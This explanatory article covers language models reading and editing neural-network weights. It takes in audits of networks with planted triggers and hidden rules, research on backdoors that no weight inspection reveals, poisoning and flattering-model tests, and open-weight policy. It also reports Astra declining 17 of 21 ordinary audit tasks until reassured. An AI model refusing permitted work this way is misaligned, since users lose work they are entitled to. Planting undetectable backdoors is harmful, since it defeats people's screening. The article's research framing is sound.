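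### Checking a result

Willison named the exact 17-gigabyte file he used, and the prompts are public. Anyone who saves both can run the same model on the same text years from now. They can also change one thing at a time, such as a channel label, and read everything the model writes before its answer.

Researchers who use hosted models can't offer this. Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, had Claude Opus 5.5 look for faults in small networks that screen radiotherapy requests. They used Claude under a general name, not a dated version, so their results describe the model as Anthropic served it on 2 November. They could see the length of Claude's reasoning but not the text. An automatic safety filter interrupted five of the eight audits of healthy networks, compared with one of the 23 audits of networks with the more obvious faults.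 Ahmed, who also used Claude, warns that the transcripts may not be reproducible because Anthropic can change the model.

An old file also remains useful for testing. The MIT networks and their answers have been online since 2 November, so newer models may have memorised them, but the August version of Qwen can't have, because it predates their publication.

A local copy of Qwen doesn't make Astra's results easier to repeat, though. Maier reports that an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face used the logs to rebuild the edited Qwen3.5-0.8B from the final MIT experiment and reran its evaluation. The engineer could do this because the edited model has open weights, but repeating Astra's search for the edit depends on OpenAI still offering the same Astra.

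Releasing a model's weights also doesn't reveal how it was trained. In *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026), the Stanford computer scientist James Landay distinguishes open-weight models from open-source ones, which should come with enough information and code for outsiders to study and modify them. Outsiders can measure how often Qwen names Pong, but they can't search its training data for the source of that skill.

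### Keeping the weights private

A company may not want to send a network's weights to OpenAI or Anthropic, because the weights may be the company's main product and can reveal something about the people in the training data. Ahmed mentions two known techniques for extracting such information. Membership inference tests whether the training data included a particular example, such as a patient's record if a hospital trained the network. Property inference recovers general facts about the whole training set.

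When a model runs on a laptop, the weights it reads and everything it writes about them stay on the owner's machine. But Qwen names the games much less reliably than Astra does.

The owner may also be able to use a frontier model without handing over the weights. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested Astra on networks they had trained on simulated patients to predict whether someone with a brain haemorrhage would die within a month. Astra used a calculation tool on the researchers' computer, which gave it the weights in some runs and only the network's predictions in others. It did equally well both ways, on networks of up to 38,401 weights. A hospital could therefore keep the weights to itself and let a hosted model query the network, although enough predictions reveal a good deal about how a network behaves.

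### Screening downloaded models

Safety researchers would like outsiders to be able to screen downloaded models cheaply and without the developer's help. A language model that reads weights on a laptop would help only if it added something to the numbers that ordinary code can calculate. Such code already calculates first-layer norms exactly and almost instantly, as Goedecke showed with three lines of Python.

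Nusrat and Nusrat measured what reading weights adds. Their networks decide whether a radiotherapy request can go to automated planning or needs a specialist, and the correct decision follows from four written rules. They planted faults in the networks through the training data. To hide a rule, they made every training request that broke it also break a second rule, so the network could ignore the first rule and still get the training cases right. Other networks learned a dose threshold that was off by 3 gray, the unit of radiation dose, or a trigger that switched off one rule for a narrow range of target volumes.

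| Method | Hidden rule found | Shifted threshold found | Trigger found | Healthy networks cleared | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude reads the weights | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 5, plus 1 forced answer | Minutes to tens of minutes each |
| Simple statistics of the weights | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | No figure |
| Claude tries up to 150 requests | 4 of 4 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 2 to 3 minutes each |
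| A script compares decisions with the rules | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0.4 seconds for all 21 |

The first-layer norm that reveals the paddle in Breakout also found the hidden rules, because a network that ignores a rule has weak weights on that rule's inputs. It found none of the shifted thresholds, so the researchers needed a different statistic for those. They chose both statistics after they knew which faults to expect, but nobody told Claude what kind of fault to look for. Nusrat and Nusrat call Claude's advantage "generality".

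They think Claude's trouble recognising healthy networks matters more than its detection rate, because an auditor who can't reliably say that nothing is wrong can't approve a model for use. The script did best at everything, but it needs a complete statement of correct behaviour, which nobody can write for a chatbot.

Liu and Yang also compared a language model with a script. They trained one network on records that missed many deaths among women farmers over 65, who made up about 4% of the patients, so it underestimated the risk for that group. With the calculation tool, Astra found the group in all six runs and placed the age limit correctly. The script, which searched combinations of patient characteristics, found the group in under a second but put the age limit at 70. The researchers knew what form the bias took when they designed the script, whereas Astra had to design its own search.

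Their results suggest that someone auditing with Qwen should probably let Python calculate the norms and ask Qwen to interpret them, which would avoid most of the long reasoning Qwen needed for Pac-Man. Without tools, Astra recovered the planted relationship in all 12 runs on networks with 353 weights, but in only four of six on networks with 3,457. With the tool, it succeeded in all 39 runs, regardless of network size. Three other GPT-6 models also read the larger networks accurately with the tool. But neither study tested an open-weight model. Exact arithmetic also doesn't guarantee a good audit, since one of the three GPT-6 models missed the women farmers altogether.

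The wording of the request matters too. Astra declined 17 of 21 audit and repair tasks when given a one-sentence instruction and no tools, mostly on the grounds that the question had no definite answer. When Liu and Yang added a paragraph telling it to make reasonable choices and continue, it declined none of 24. An auditor who took the refusals to mean that nothing was wrong would have missed real faults.

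The evidence on language models, which are what most people download, is thinner. Qwen did better than guessing only on the easiest of the poisoning tests. Kundu got a more encouraging result with a frontier model, Claude Opus 5.5, which picked out the flattering version of Gemma 3 270M from its weights in six of six runs. Guessing would achieve that one time in 64. Astra had failed the same task four times. Kundu gave Claude Gemma's vocabulary and input layer, which may have helped.

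Specialised readers also benefit from open release. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences* (2025) introduced Diff Interpretation Tuning and found that its adapter could make fine-tuned models report hidden behaviours. Outsiders can attach such an adapter only if they have the model's weights.

No reader, however capable, can give a complete guarantee. Nusrat and Nusrat cite research showing that an attacker can build hidden triggers that no efficient inspection of the weights would reveal. Screening can therefore catch problems caused by carelessness or bad luck more reliably than those a determined developer hides.

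### Will language models replace training?

Takehi and colleagues predict that it will soon be normal for language models to optimise weights directly. In their view, deep learning has always relied on small mathematical optimisers, such as Adam and Muon, that encode people's simplistic assumptions. A language model could instead reason about what each part of a network should compute.

Goedecke expects language models to help AI research by improving training. He notes that the MIT result excites people because a superhuman ability to improve language models could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems. But he doesn't expect direct edits to have that effect, for the same reason that programmers change the source code instead of patching a compiled program. A developer who trains a new version from scratch also loses any edits to the old one but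 keeps improvements to the training method.

Scale supports Goedecke's prediction. Qwen 3.8 27B would need about eight years to write out the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B once, at five tokens per weight and the speed of the Pac-Man run. Training adjusts all of them many thousands of times. A language model can instead write code that sets the weights, as Astra did for Go. But designing a procedure that computes good weights is close to improving training, so in that case the two predictions differ less than they seem to.

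In the experiments so far, training and other conventional methods have also done better on most tasks. Neither the agents tested by Marasini and colleagues nor Astra, in Barry's comparison, did clearly better than conventional methods at repairing a language model. According to *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller*, Salloum and Ali used Astra's published logs to design another optimisation method, which beat Astra's repair with fewer forward passes. In that case, Astra mainly contributed an idea for a better algorithm.

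*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence for the MIT view. Frontier models edited weaker ones without gradients, working from sixteen examples, and the edits they finished did as well as fine-tuning. On models with 7 billion weights, six finished edits averaged 89.7%, compared with 73.0% for LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute. Those averages exclude unfinished runs, and the editing models also drew on prior knowledge of the task. The paper concludes that the method adds "legibility, not accuracy".

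Legible weights can be valuable because they allow small repairs. Claude repaired each radiotherapy fault it found by changing a median of three of the network's 433 weights, few enough for a physicist to check, whereas fine-tuning changed nearly all of them. But some of Claude's repairs used weights of 100,000 or more, and the largest number the common 16-bit format can hold is 65,504. In that format, most of the networks with such weights produced an undefined score for every request. An undefined score isn't above zero, so every request went to automated planning, including those that needed a specialist. Anyone who repairs a network this way has to test it at the precision at which it will run.

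Writing weights directly looks most useful when there is no training data yet. Alvi and Arróyave (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming for Materials Science*, had Claude models write small networks that predict the properties of alloys, without showing the models any measurements. On five tasks, the rankings from Claude Opus 5.5's networks had correlations of 0.64 to 0.79 with the measured rankings, where 1 is perfect agreement. The best of five simple rules reached 0.47 to 0.62. Standard methods caught up once they had a few dozen measurements to train on. The researchers had less success asking models to read and edit networks that someone else had trained.

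Willison's test provides little evidence for either prediction. Qwen recognised what a finished network does, mostly from its input layer. It didn't make the network play better, and the game networks it writes itself score almost nothing. If anything, the result makes weight reading less alarming, because a model that can't write a working Breakout network can often still recognise one.

### When nobody can take the model back

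OpenAI can withdraw Astra, restrict who uses it and monitor what they do with it. Alibaba can't do any of this with the copies of Qwen 3.8 27B that people have already downloaded. People who hold a model's weights can also alter its safeguards. A developer that releases weights therefore has the most control before the release.

For example, a developer can leave cyberattack material out of the training data. That may not remove all of a model's hacking skill, because some of it probably comes from general programming ability, which the developer wants to keep.

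Weight reading would be even harder to filter out. Goworek and colleagues suspect that it comes from training on long coding tasks, and there is no obvious body of text about it to delete. Developers also have little reason to try, because recognising Pac-Man in a toy network is harmless. Weight reading matters for policy because the ability spread so fast. Astra could do it in September, and by early November people could download a model that did it almost as well.

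In the United States, the debate over open-weight models is mostly about China, where developers release the best ones. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, published the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). The version from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) sets out five findings:

- American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and much of that use is hard to track.
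- They choose these models for their low cost, adaptability and near-frontier performance, which no American open-weight model matches at the price.
- Much of China's apparent progress comes from capabilities that its developers extracted from American models.
- China releases open weights as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on it.
- The risks grow as the models improve, and ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how they behave.

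The chairs compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which spread because it was cheap and worked well. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairs warn that removing the models later would take years and cost taxpayers billions. The chairs want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

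The companies' own accounts partly support this. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised Qwen models that help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system. That is real dependence, although six months is much less than the years the chairs fear. A downloaded model also keeps working if its developer withdraws support.

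Airbnb uses servers in the United States, and the committees accept that this substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China. Landay, who is more cautious, told Krywko that models of unknown origin might "phone home" with data. A file of weights can't open a network connection by itself, so this danger depends on the software that runs the model and the tools the model can use. Hidden behaviour is harder to rule out. The chairs' last finding describes the problem that weight auditing would have to solve, and the available weight readers can't yet solve it for a large language model.

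Supporters of open weights stress competition and access. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Krywko that open weights let a company with few chips reach users through other companies' computers. Chan thinks it would be a mistake for American labs to give up on them. Dean Ball of OpenAI, which keeps its best models closed, has warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could be "a dystopian hellscape".

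In *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), an August article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, Chinese industry experts call the investigation politically driven and warn that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The higher costs are plausible, since the chairs themselves say that American developers offer nothing comparable at the price. To fix this, the chairs propose a national effort to develop American models that companies can download and adapt.
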